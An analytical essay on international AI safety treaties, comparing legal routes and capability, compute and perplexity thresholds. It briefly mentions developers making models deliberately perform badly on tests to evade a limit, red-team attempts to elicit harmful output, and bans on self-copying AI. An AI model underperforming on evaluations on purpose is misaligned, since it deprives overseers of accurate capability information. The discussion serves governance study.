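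In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) propose a treaty of this kind that would require rigorous oversight of any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Auditors would examine the model and the developer's information security and risk management. An international network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, could pause development if the risks were unacceptable.

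Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention is one precedent, but the 1997 OECD Anti-Bribery Convention may be a better guide for AI because it expressly requires each party to make companies liable, as well as people. If a company bribes a foreign official, its home country must be able to punish the company. Experts from other member countries review each party's laws and its enforcement of them, and publish their findings.

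These reviews can embarrass a government, but they cannot force it to prosecute. In February 2025, President Trump ordered a pause on most new cases under the American foreign bribery law, though the United States remained a party to the convention. A party to an AI treaty could likewise have an adequate law but stop enforcing it. Unless the treaty gave them further remedies, other parties could only object or, after a serious breach, suspend their own obligations.

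A threshold in the treaty's main text would also be hard to change. Treaty amendments usually need ratification, and often bind only the governments that ratify them. Few parliaments could ratify amendments as often as some researchers recommend revising thresholds. Scholefield and colleagues cite two who recommend revising compute thresholds as often as every couple of months, and describe a proposal in which the parties would meet at least once a year to review the threshold.

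Negotiating the treaty would take time too. According to Goldberg's *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN*, the UN has discussed autonomous weapons since 2013, and efforts to negotiate a binding treaty on them recently suffered a setback. Some researchers in Scholefield and colleagues' review therefore prefer to strengthen existing institutions and non-binding agreements. That would be quicker but leave a government free to change its mind.

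### Incorporating a technical standard

A treaty can state the duty and leave the threshold to a technical document, a technique lawyers call incorporation by reference. Parties might agree, for example, to prohibit the release of any model that reaches "the level in Annex A, as amended from time to time" unless its developer has taken the listed mitigations. Without the phrase "as amended from time to time", the parties might be bound only by the version of the annex that existed when they joined.

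#### Aviation

The Chicago Convention of 1944 created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency whose governing council adopts technical standards by a two-thirds vote. A standard takes effect unless a majority of member states formally disapproves. [Re]Group Playbook, a UN Foundation newsletter, reports that ICAO now keeps its standards in 19 annexes and leaves implementation and enforcement to national regulators.

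A country that cannot comply with an International Civil Aviation Organization standard must notify the organization of the difference. This lets it opt out openly, but other countries need not recognise pilots' licences or aircraft certificates that fall below the minimum standards. An AI agreement could use the same arrangement, though a government that opted out of a threshold on biological weapons would endanger people in other countries.

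#### Shipping

Shipping shows how much the voting rule matters. Under the 1960 version of the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS), an amendment entered into force only after two-thirds of the parties had formally accepted it. Governments adopted six sets of amendments between 1966 and 1973, and none entered into force.

In 1974, governments reversed the rule for amending SOLAS, the international treaty on safety at sea. Under the current procedure, called tacit acceptance, most technical amendments take effect on a fixed date unless objections come from more than a third of the parties, or from parties that together have at least half of the world's merchant tonnage. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, governments used this procedure to introduce a security code for ships and ports, which they adopted in December 2002 and made binding from July 2004.

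Countries can also become bound by standards they did not negotiate. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea requires states to hold their ships to "generally accepted" international rules on pollution, even when those rules come from treaties they have not joined. A country that joined an AI treaty with a similar clause would have to follow a threshold once enough other countries had adopted it.

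#### Applying this to AI

EU law already gives legal effect to technical standards on AI. Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026) reports that in October the EU published the reference of the first harmonised standard under its AI Act. Companies do not have to use the standard, but those that do are presumed to meet the Act's requirements on quality management. The standard covers high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, and sets no capability threshold for general-purpose models.

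A treaty could not sensibly incorporate developers' frameworks "as amended from time to time". Anthropic revised its framework several times in the first half of 2026. If a treaty had given that framework legal effect, each revision could have changed the United States' obligations to other countries. The parties would instead have to copy the useful thresholds into a standard that no single company could edit.

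National laws would also need to change. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds that the jurisdictions' rules cover much the same subjects but differ on which models they apply to. Seventeen of the twenty define general-purpose AI, but only the European Union and South Korea combine a definition with a numerical trigger. The other governments would have to give a treaty's numerical threshold legal effect at home, and some constitutions limit how far a parliament can adopt rules that a foreign body may later change.

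The main difficulty for AI is that there is no agreed way to measure dangerous capabilities yet. By contrast, ICAO can specify how long a runway's safety area must be, and any competent surveyor can measure it. A fast amendment procedure will let governments correct a poor AI threshold, but they will still need a way to work out the right one.

### Pledge and review

The Paris Agreement of 2015 allows each country to choose its own climate target. A party must submit a target, report its progress and submit a more ambitious target every five years. It must also take domestic measures to try to meet the target, but the treaty does not require it to succeed. A committee examines problems with compliance in a way the agreement describes as "non-adversarial and non-punitive".

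An AI version would be fairly easy to start because companies already publish thresholds. Each government would collect its developers' thresholds, or set its own, and submit them to an international secretariat. Each year, the government would report which models had approached or crossed a threshold and what happened afterwards. Other governments could question the report.

Pledge and review would make publication and reporting legal obligations even if the thresholds remained voluntary. A company could sign a pledge at Seoul and then publish no framework, whereas under pledge and review, its government would be in breach if that government submitted nothing. Over time, governments would also build up comparable records, which could help them negotiate a common threshold.

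The climate record is discouraging, however. Only 13 of the Paris Agreement's 195 parties met the February 2025 deadline for submitting new targets. Countries that missed it faced criticism but no penalty.

The method also suits climate change better than AI. If one country cuts its emissions, it reduces the total whatever its neighbours do. But if nine countries require strong mitigations and the tenth lets a company publish the weights of an equally dangerous model, anyone can use that model. A treaty could require each new threshold to be at least as strict as the last, as the Paris Agreement does with its targets, but governments might then start with weak thresholds to leave room to tighten them later.

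### Contracts with an international body

Companies can sign contracts with the international bodies that treaties create. The World Health Organization (WHO) does this to prepare for influenza pandemics.

In 2007, Indonesia stopped sharing samples of the H5N1 bird flu virus with the WHO's laboratory network. Its government complained that countries provided such samples free and companies used them to make vaccines that Indonesians could not afford. After four years of negotiation, WHO members adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework. The framework is a resolution, not a treaty, but it includes a standard contract for companies that want virus material from the network.

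A vaccine manufacturer that signs the agreement must choose at least two commitments from a list of six. It might promise to donate at least 10% of the vaccine it makes during a pandemic and reserve another 10% for the WHO at an affordable price. These commitments bind the company even if its home government has done nothing, and disputes can go to arbitration. More than a dozen manufacturers have signed.

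Most of the promises apply only once a pandemic begins, and there has been no influenza pandemic since the framework was adopted in 2011. So nobody knows whether a manufacturer would hand over scarce vaccine while its own government was demanding it.

An AI contract could similarly require a company to share its test results and delay a model above an agreed threshold until outside experts had checked its mitigations. The company and the international body would have to agree to any change in the threshold unless the contract let a panel of experts update it. After a breach, the body could seek whatever remedy the contract allowed, such as payment or an order from an arbitrator. Other states would have no claim against the company's government.

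The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, has signed an agreement with Microsoft in Strasbourg (Daws, 2026, *Council of Europe and Microsoft sign AI cooperation agreement*). The Council of Europe (2026) presents it as a framework for cooperation to promote human rights in the age of AI. The agreement shows that such a body can deal directly with a developer, but cooperation on human rights is a much smaller commitment for a company than a promise to hold back a product.

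Vaccine companies signed because the WHO's network had viruses they needed. An AI body would need something comparable to offer. It could hold secret test questions about chemical and biological weapons that a company could not safely compile itself, or issue test results that regulators in many countries accepted. Without such an incentive, the most careful developers would probably sign, but not the most reckless.

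### Certifying countries and restricting trade

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries instead of companies. It would set minimum standards for regulating advanced AI, then check whether each country had adopted them in law and could enforce them. National regulators would continue to deal with the developers, which would reduce the risk of international inspectors learning trade secrets.

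Certified countries would ban imports of products that relied on AI from uncertified countries. They could also stop exporting advanced chips to uncertified countries. Suppose country A lost its certificate because its regulator ignored unlicensed training runs. If a company in certified country B had built accounting software on a model from country A, it could no longer sell that software in any certified market until it switched models.

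One proposal would make enforcement a condition of certification, so that a country would lose its own certificate if it kept trading with uncertified countries. Normally, governments must find the political will to punish a violator, and each would prefer to leave that to others. Under this rule, punishment would be automatic, and governments would have to act together to prevent it.

Aviation again provides a precedent. The US Federal Aviation Administration assesses whether other countries' regulators meet ICAO standards, and if they don't, it can restrict flights to the United States by those countries' airlines. It downgraded Mexico in May 2021, and Mexican airlines, even those with good safety records, could not add US services until Mexico regained the top rating in September 2023.

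Trager and colleagues also point to the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that operates without a treaty. It sets rules against money laundering and publishes "black" and "grey" lists of countries with weak controls. Banks and governments treat listed countries with more caution, which gives those countries a reason to change their laws. An AI certification scheme could also begin without a treaty if enough jurisdictions with large markets required certification in their own laws.

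The organisation's members or board could update the standards, and a country that fell below them would lose market access without a court case. Trager and colleagues cite research that found treaties tied to trade or finance are the most likely to achieve their aims. Of the seven routes, this one puts the most pressure on governments that would rather not join.

But the pressure depends on which countries are outside. Certified countries could probably manage without AI products from a small state, but many of their companies depend on American models and chips. If the United States or China refused certification, the other members would have to choose between cutting themselves off from it and abandoning the rule. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that the departure of a few key markets could lead others to leave. Customs officers would also find it hard to tell which model helped write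 a piece of software. *[Re]Group Playbook* describes a less ambitious arrangement, in which an "ICAO for AI" would set the safety rules while countries settled export controls and access to computing power in separate deals.

### A framework convention with protocols

A framework convention is a treaty that sets general aims, creates institutions and leaves detailed duties to later agreements called protocols. Countries that cannot yet agree on a safety threshold could still use such a treaty to commit to sharing information, meeting regularly and negotiating a threshold.

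The 1985 convention on the ozone layer contained no limits on the chemicals that were destroying it. The Montreal Protocol added them two years later. Its parties can vote to tighten the limits on chemicals it already covers, and the change binds every party, including those that voted against it, six months after they receive notice. If consensus fails, the vote needs two-thirds of the parties present, with majorities among both developing and developed countries. Covering a new chemical requires a formal amendment. An AI protocol could likewise let its parties tighten an existing threshold by vote but require ratification to cover a new kind of risk.

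Other framework conventions took longer to produce results. Governments adopted the UN climate convention in 1992, but the binding emissions targets of its Kyoto Protocol took effect only in 2005. The United States had joined the convention but never ratified the protocol. The 2003 tobacco convention's protocol on illicit trade came into force in 2018. A country is bound only by the parts it joins, and the remedies for a breach are those the convention or protocol provides.

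Scholefield and colleagues describe advice from the legal scholars Matthijs Maas and José Jaime Villalobos on how to avoid an empty framework convention. Maas and Villalobos recommend that the convention list its planned protocols, set a deadline for negotiating each, and specify from the outset how parties will verify compliance. This would help, though governments could fail to agree despite the deadlines.

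#### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The Council of Europe has produced a framework convention on AI, which it calls the first legally binding international treaty on the subject. TRT World's *Council of Europe adopts first global treaty on Artificial Intelligence* reports that the council's 46 member states, the EU and 11 other states, including the United States, spent two years on the text. The convention opened for signature in September 2024.

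The Council of Europe (2026) counted 21 signatories to its AI convention after Albania signed in June, but the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists only one ratification, by the EU on 15 May 2026. According to the Council of Europe, the convention needs five ratifications to take effect, at least three of them from the organisation's member states. The EU is not a member state, so the convention still needs four more ratifications, including at least three from member states. It would then take effect after at least another three months. For example, if the fourth ratification arrived on 15 January 2027, the convention would take effect on 1 May.

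*Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio, reports that the lawyer Mujib Jimoh sees the convention as "expressive hard law", a treaty that is binding in form but for now mainly lets governments signal their support. The law of treaties does already give signatories one duty, which is not to defeat the convention's object and purpose before they decide whether to ratify.

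The convention would do little for safety thresholds even if it were in force. It concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and sets no capability threshold. It excludes national defence and most research on systems that are not yet available for use, so it would barely affect a dangerous model during training. Portfolio notes that the conference of the parties would interpret the convention and monitor its implementation, but could not act as a court or impose sanctions.

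Each party also chooses how to deal with private companies. The EU has declared that it will apply the convention's principles to them through its AI Act. Norway will apply the principles to companies directly, while Ukraine has promised "other appropriate measures". Developers in different countries could therefore have quite different obligations under the same treaty.

Its parties could later add a protocol on dangerous capabilities, which would let them use existing institutions. But China has not signed, and a human rights body may not be the best place to negotiate limits on AI help with nerve agents.

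### Which route fits which aim

| Route | Whom it binds, and to what | Who can change the threshold | What follows a breach | Precedent | Main weakness for AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing duties | States, to take reasonable care and prevent weapons-making | Nobody directly; the standard develops through practice and court rulings | A duty to stop and repair the damage, if a court has jurisdiction | Trail smelter | Governments dispute what it requires, and it works mostly after harm |
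| Duty to regulate | States, to pass and enforce laws on developers | The parties, usually by an amendment they must ratify | Diplomatic claims, suspended obligations and any remedy in the treaty | OECD Anti-Bribery Convention | Slow to negotiate and revise |
| Incorporated standard | States, to apply a standard as updated | A technical body or the parties, often by tacit acceptance | The main treaty's remedies; other states may refuse recognition | ICAO annexes; SOLAS | No agreed way to measure dangerous capabilities |
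| Pledge and review | States, to submit targets and report on them | Each state, for itself | Questions and criticism | Paris Agreement | One lax state can undo the others' efforts |
| Contract | The company that signs, to keep its terms | Both sides, or a panel they appoint | Arbitration or another agreed remedy | WHO influenza framework | Reckless companies need not sign |
| Certification | Countries that want market access, to meet minimum standards | The certifying body | Loss of certificate and trade | US aviation ratings; Financial Action Task Force | Excluding the United States or China would be very costly |
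| Framework convention | States, first to general duties and later to any protocols they join | The parties, under each protocol's rules | Whatever the convention or protocol provides | Ozone convention and Montreal Protocol | States can join the framework and avoid the limits |

A government that wants grounds to object to a dangerous release tomorrow can use only existing law, which is better for demanding an investigation than for enforcing a precise limit. Pledge and review suits countries that want to compare their thresholds before they trust one another enough to adopt a common one. Contracts are best for getting test results from willing companies, especially if their home governments are slow to act. A framework convention makes sense if states agree that the problem is serious but not on what to do about it.

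If the aim is a common limit that developers cannot rewrite, the strongest combination is a treaty that requires states to regulate developers and an annex that sets the threshold and can be amended by tacit acceptance. The treaty duty gives other states a legal claim against any state that breaches it, and states can update the annex faster than the treaty as the technology changes. Certification could then put pressure on countries that stay out, provided most of the large AI markets have already joined.

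## Writing one threshold that all parties can apply

Even if parties can amend an annex quickly, it is no use to them if they interpret it differently. Suppose a treaty bars the release of any model that gives "substantial help" with a biological weapon. American testers might decide that a new model doesn't give substantial help while Chinese testers decide that it does, and the treaty would provide no way to determine who was right.

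Drafters have to base the threshold on something that different governments can measure, and describe it in enough detail that every government gets the same result. They also need a way to revise the threshold, because developers keep finding ways to produce the same abilities with less computing power.

### Risk, outcome, capability and compute

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, describes four kinds of threshold in its 2025 paper *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*.

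A risk threshold limits the probability of a given amount of harm. A treaty might require that the chance of a model contributing to more than 1,000 deaths stay below 1 in 10,000 a year. Scholefield and colleagues note that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has a similar goal for reactors, whose chance of core damage should be below 1 in 10,000 a year. Engineers can estimate that chance from long records of how often pumps and valves fail. Nobody has comparable records for AI, and a general-purpose model has no fixed list of uses whose risks an analyst could add up. A company could produce a figure for its own model, but other governments would have little reason to trust it.

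An outcome threshold starts from events that must not happen, such as a mass poisoning. Meta used this method in its framework of February 2025. The developer writes scenarios of how an attacker could cause the event, then tests whether its model could "uniquely enable" one of them. Meta also considers how it plans to release the model, so the developer is usually best placed to apply the threshold. But the tests cover only the scenarios that somebody thought of, which is a serious gap when customers keep finding new uses. And if a competitor has already released a model that can guide the attack, the next model does not "uniquely" enable it, which makes the threshold easier for later developers to stay under.

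Capability thresholds are the most common kind in company frameworks. They track danger more directly than thresholds based on computing power, and they are easier to apply than estimates of risk. Developers, outside auditors and government institutes can all apply them if they have access to the model and to subject experts. However, a capability test reveals little about who will use the model after its release, and testers cannot look for an ability they haven't imagined. Many of the abilities being tested also have good uses, such as finding new drugs.

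A compute threshold is much easier to apply. For the usual kind of language model, a common approximation is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens,

where parameters are the adjustable numbers in the model and tokens are the words and pieces of words it learns from. A model with 400 billion parameters that learns from 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ calculations, or FLOP. A company can work this out before training starts, and a government can compare the answer with the company's chips and electricity use.

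Compute is only a rough guide to danger. A small model trained on specialised biological data might be dangerous yet fall below a compute threshold, while a much larger model that is good only at translation would exceed it. Researchers also disagree about which compute to count. Some would include only the main training run, and others would add later fine-tuning and even the compute used to run the finished model.

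### OpenAI's proposal to use perplexity

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI suggested another measure, perplexity, for use alongside other tests. In *People must remain in control of the future*, its chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, propose limits on how far AI may surpass people. They want developers to show that they have sufficient mitigations before passing each of a series of capability thresholds based on perplexity and the other tests. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the idea builds on a 22 November essay by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist.

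Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If a passage has N tokens and the model gives the correct next token a probability of p₁, p₂ and so on, then

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N).

A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. Better models have lower scores.

This measure doesn't depend on guessing what people will do with the model, which is an advantage for a technology without fixed uses. It also reflects most improvements in training methods, which a count of calculations misses. But Pachocki accepts that the scores are hard to compare between companies and do not capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), which draws on a TechCrunch report. OpenAI has published its own scores over time,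 but it calculates them with internal code, so outsiders cannot check them.

Scores are hard to compare partly because companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models give a passage the same probability, e⁻²⁰⁸. If the first model's developer splits the passage into 100 tokens, that model's perplexity is e²·⁰⁸, or about 8. If the second model's developer splits it into 130, that model's perplexity is e¹·⁶, or about 5. The second model looks much better, although both predict the passage equally well. Governments could solve this by averaging over characters instead of tokens and using secret texts that no developer has trained on.

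They could not fix the reasoning problem so easily, and a perplexity score would not measure whether a model can help with nerve agents. Perplexity might eventually replace compute for choosing which models to examine. OpenAI has not proposed a number for the first threshold, and suggests only that developers should have to show they can monitor a model's behaviour before crossing it.

### Three companies' thresholds for biological and chemical weapons

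Most large developers already have a capability threshold for help with biological and chemical weapons, so these thresholds are the natural place to look for common wording. The table compares the lower thresholds in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, Anthropic's policy of February 2026 and Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
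| Who gets the help | Novices with a basic relevant technical background | People with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree | Actors with low to medium resources |
| What they could do | Create known biological or chemical threats | Make or obtain, and deploy, weapons that could cause catastrophic damage | Cause severe harm with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons |
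| How much help | "Meaningful" assistance that enables them to do it | Significant help | Enough to add to the expected harm on a severe scale |
| Compared with | Tools available in 2021 | What was possible in 2023 | No date in the threshold |

OpenAI's and Anthropic's thresholds describe nearly the same kind of attacker. Google DeepMind's depends on the attacker's budget rather than their training. A rich group without any scientists would fit OpenAI's description but perhaps not Google DeepMind's, while an experienced virologist working alone on a small budget would fit only Google DeepMind's.

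None of the three companies gives a number for the amount of help. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post on the 2025 version, objects that OpenAI's threshold could mean enabling 0.01% of novices or all of them. Google DeepMind's threshold refers to expected harm, so it is partly a risk threshold and has the same problem of estimating probabilities.

The choice of baseline can determine whether any model crosses a threshold. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), the source for Anthropic's 2023 baseline, distinguishes a baseline fixed at one date from a moving one, which compares each model with whatever is already available. With a moving baseline, the danger can grow without any model crossing the threshold, which the forum calls "risk creep". Suppose the threshold is a rise of 10 percentage points in the share of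 novices who could make a pathogen, and each new model adds 3 points to what the last one allowed. After five models the share has risen by 15 points, but no model has added more than 3. With a baseline fixed before the first model, the fourth model crosses the threshold.

Companies have a reasonable objection to a fixed date. If a competitor has already released an equally capable model without mitigations, holding back a second greatly disadvantages its developer and protects hardly anyone. OpenAI and Google both allow themselves some adjustment in that situation. A treaty that also bound the competitor would remove most of the reason for such adjustments.

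The texts a drafter would work from are also changing. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that OpenAI was revising its whole safety framework. In May, OpenAI (2026) had published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how its practices match California's law and the EU code, while keeping the older framework as the basis for its decisions.

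### A common wording

A shared threshold could read as follows, with figures that are only illustrative:

> A model reaches this threshold if, with its mitigations switched off, it adds at least 10 percentage points to the share of people who can complete every stage of making an agent on the attached list. The share is measured among people with an undergraduate science degree and a budget of $50,000. The baseline is the share among similar people who have the literature and search tools of 2021 but no AI model.

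Testers switch off the mitigations because the threshold is meant to measure what the model could do if someone stole it or got round its filters. The education requirement comes from Anthropic, the date comes from OpenAI, and the budget reflects Google DeepMind's concern with resources. The date falls before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, which avoids an argument over whether GPT-4, released in March 2023, belongs in a 2023 baseline. Governments could draw up the list of agents starting from the lists that the Australia Group, an informal group of exporting countries, already publishes for export controls.

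This wording also suggests a way to test whether a model meets the threshold. Scholefield and colleagues describe a proposal by a researcher named Righetti to start with evidence that would convince a sceptical policymaker and work backwards to a practical test. His example is a randomised trial in which only some of the non-experts have the model. Volunteers could carry out the separate stages of making a pathogen, using harmless substitutes.

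The size of the rise determines how large that trial must be. If 2% of volunteers succeed without the model and 12% with it, about 100 people in each group would usually be enough to detect the difference, by the standard statistical criteria. If the figures are instead 0.1% and 0.9%, the model has made success nine times as likely, and among 1,000 would-be attackers it would produce nine successes instead of one. But the rise is only 0.8 points, far below the threshold, and a trial would need about 1,200 people in each group to detect it. Drafters who want to catch that model need either a very expensive test or a cheaper, less reliable set of questions in its place.

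OpenAI would have to replace "meaningful" with a number and state a budget, but could keep its baseline. Anthropic would also need a number and would have to move its baseline from 2023 to 2021, but could keep a separate threshold for help with deploying a weapon. Google DeepMind would have to change the most. It would need to specify the attacker's education, adopt a fixed date, and count successes instead of estimating expected harm. Radiological and nuclear weapons would need another clause.

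OpenAI and Anthropic also have higher thresholds for models that could help experts make new kinds of weapon. A common version of these thresholds would be much harder to write, because nobody can list weapons that have not been invented, and few governments could recruit enough expert teams for a trial.

### Compute limits in treaty proposals

Researchers who have drafted whole treaties mostly prefer to base the threshold on compute. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) argue that capability tests cannot find unknown dangers, whereas a compute limit is objective and applies before the model exists.

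*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements. Four give figures: the proposal by Al Ramiah and colleagues, a draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by Anthony Aguirre.

| Proposal | Regulated above | Prohibited above | Processing speed prohibited above |
|---|---|---|---|
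| Scher and colleagues | 10²² FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP | None |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | None | 10²⁵ FLOP | None |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10¹⁹ FLOP per second |
| Aguirre | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁰ FLOP per second |

Above a prohibited level, nobody may train the model at all. Above a regulated level, a developer may go ahead under supervision, which means monitoring for Scher and colleagues and a licence for Miotti and colleagues and Aguirre. A company planning a run of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP would need a licence under *A Narrow Path* but would have to cancel the run under Scher and colleagues' draft. Today it would come under the EU's stricter duties and fall below the threshold in California. (Al Ramiah and colleagues' own paper is less strict than the table suggests, because it gives 10²⁵ FLOP as an example of a ceiling that would trigger "higher scrutiny".)

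The speed limits restrict how quickly anyone could reach the total. Performing 10²⁷ calculations at Aguirre's maximum speed would take 10²⁷ ÷ 10²⁰ = 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days. At the limit set by Miotti and colleagues, it would take more than three years. Scher and colleagues also prohibit adding more than 10²³ FLOP of further training to an existing model, which closes a loophole for companies that already own a large model.

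A prohibition at 10²⁴ FLOP would be drastic, because nobody could lawfully train another model on the scale of GPT-4, which outside researchers estimate took about 2 × 10²⁵. Some earlier proposals had lower figures. In 2023 Miotti and a co-author, Akash Wasil, suggested 10²¹, a millionth of the level that *A Narrow Path* prohibits. Another proposal, by Tolga Bilge, would allow only a joint international laboratory to train models between 10²³ and 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and would ban anything larger.

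Scholefield and colleagues propose a two-part design in which the compute threshold selects the models that the AI safety institutes examine, but does not determine whether a model is acceptable. The institutes test each model during development, with access to its inner workings where necessary, and may ask the developer for a reasoned case that the risk is low enough. The state has to enforce any pause. The design has no exemption for an international laboratory, and would ideally cover military models.

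This is a better use of a compute threshold than an outright ban, because the institutes can clear a large model that turns out to be harmless. It still misses dangerous models below the threshold. Scholefield and colleagues would let the institutes add other measures to catch some of these, which could include a high score on a standard biology test.

### How quickly a fixed limit goes out of date

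Developers learn to train models more efficiently, so a given ability needs less compute each year. If the amount falls by a factor of r every year, an ability that takes C₀ today will take

C₀ / rᵗ

after t years. At threefold a year, what takes 10²⁵ FLOP now will take 10²⁵ ÷ 9, or about 1.1 × 10²⁴, after two years. At sixfold, it will take about 2.8 × 10²³.

These rates are uncertain. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the compute needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly five to fourteen months. At that rate, the compute needed falls by a factor of about 2.8 a year, with an interval of roughly 1.8 to 5.3.

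| Yearly fall in compute needed | What takes 10²⁵ FLOP now will take, after two years | After five years | Time for a tenfold fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 times | 3.1 × 10²⁴ | 5.3 × 10²³ | 3.9 years |
| 3 times | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 4.1 × 10²² | 2.1 years |
| 5.3 times | 3.6 × 10²³ | 2.4 × 10²¹ | 1.4 years |
| 6 times | 2.8 × 10²³ | 1.3 × 10²¹ | 1.3 years |

Sixfold is therefore slightly faster than the top of that estimate's range. But the study measured how well models from 2012 to 2023 predict text, and dangerous abilities may follow a different trend. A developer can also train a small model on a larger one's answers, which can suddenly make an ability much cheaper to develop.

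As the compute needed to train a model of a given capability falls, governments face a second problem, because they can write a lower limit into an annex long before they can enforce it. A cluster of 10,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, can perform 10²⁵ calculations in about a month if each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations per second. If the compute needed falls threefold a year, then after two years about 1,100 chips could train an equally capable model in the same time. If it falls sixfold a year, about 280 could. Koopmanschap and Barten think that facilities with 10,000 such chips are still mostly detectable unless someone deliberately hides them, but that smaller ones are much harder to detect.

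### Ways to revise the number

The Doha Amendment, which set a second round of emissions limits under the Kyoto Protocol, shows how slow a full treaty amendment can be. Governments adopted it in December 2012, and it took effect on 31 December 2020, the last day of the period it covered. If the compute needed to reach a given capability fell by a factor of three each year, a compute limit left unchanged for eight years would end up thousands of times too high.

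A simplified procedure for amending annexes is faster but may still be too slow. Listing the Novichok agents under the Chemical Weapons Convention took nearly twenty months. In that time, the compute needed for a given ability would fall about sixfold at the slower rate and twentyfold at the faster one. If changes took effect unless enough parties objected within ninety days, it would fall only by a factor of 1.3 to 1.6 in that period. The parties would still have to decide who proposes a change and on what evidence.

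An expert body could do both, or could change the number itself. The EU has partly done this by letting the Commission update the AI Act's compute threshold without a new law. Scholefield and colleagues would give the job to the safety institutes. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that experts keep a broad set of capability tests and lower the limit whenever a model achieves a given result with less compute than before. For example, if the first model to score 70% used 10²⁵ FLOP and a later one reached the same score with 4 × 10²⁴, the experts could cut the limit by 60%.

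Developers could exploit a limit tied to evidence by concealing their efficiency gains or making their models do badly on the tests. Governments may also be reluctant to let officials they don't control stop a project worth billions. They would probably be more willing to give those officials authority over a threshold that only requires testing.

The treaty could instead contain a formula that divides the limit by three every year. The parties wouldn't have to meet to update the limit, and companies could plan ahead. But that rate might be wrong. If compute requirements fell sixfold a year, the limit would be four times too high after two years. If they fell only 1.8-fold a year, the limit would be nearly three times too low after two years and would cover many models it wasn't meant to cover.

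The best arrangement is probably to cut the limit automatically each year, letting an expert body correct the cut within fixed bounds and the parties overturn it by vote. Delay then leaves the limit tighter instead of looser. A capability threshold needs less upkeep of this kind because its wording could stay the same for years while experts updated the tests and the list of agents.

### When to relax a limit

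Governments will also want to know when a restriction can end. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) looked at eight treaties and found none with specific conditions for ending the treaty altogether. They mostly set out how a single state may leave.

Finke judges possible conditions by four criteria, given here from most to least important. First, a condition should be accurate, meaning that it is met only when the risks have been dealt with. Second, it should leave states enough sovereignty that they do not feel trapped. Third, the parties should be able to verify it. Fourth, it helps if earlier treaties have used something similar successfully.

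A fixed expiry date is very easy to verify, but it doesn't indicate whether AI has become safer. Developers could also spend the last year of the agreement preparing to train enormous models the day after it ends. A period without serious AI incidents would be somewhat better evidence of safety. But good results under the limit may not last without it, and someone who wanted to keep the limit could cause an incident on purpose.

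Finke thinks the most accurate condition for relaxing a treaty's limit would be progress in safety research together with society's readiness for more capable AI. This is harder to verify, as one of his examples shows. Researchers paid testers to try to make an AI system produce harmful output, and in 3,000 hours none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the researchers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. A treaty that relied on the first result would have relaxed its limit too early.

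He therefore recommends postponing the choice. The compute limit would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose the conditions for raising it. If the parties could not agree on those conditions in time, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A state could also leave on four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances.

Letting the limit expire after five years unless the parties extend it seems sensible given how little anyone knows about the right conditions. But it gives a strong position to any government that wants the limit to disappear, which only has to reject every proposal for five years and then refuse an extension. A better default would keep the limit in place until a large majority voted to raise it, though some states might then refuse to join. A fixed compute limit would also become much looser over five years unless the parties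 kept lowering it.

Finke adds that a threshold based on capability may not need to be relaxed, because it restricts the danger directly. If better mitigations made a dangerous ability safe to release, the treaty could allow its release without changing the threshold.

### Prohibitions and red lines

Other campaigners want governments to start with bans. In September 2025, during the UN General Assembly, more than 200 scientists and public figures launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines. They asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on international bans on the most dangerous uses and behaviours of AI, and on ways to enforce them. Their examples include giving AI control over nuclear launches, releasing systems that help people develop weapons of mass destruction, and building systems that can copy or greatly improve themselves without human permission. The agreement would build on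 companies' own commitments and hold every advanced developer to the same thresholds.

Supporters of prohibition argue that some harms are too large or too permanent to manage with licences. Aguirre, for one, thinks people should never develop certain levels of AI capability. A ban is also easier for the public to understand than a score on a virology test, and governments can agree on the principle before experts work out the details.

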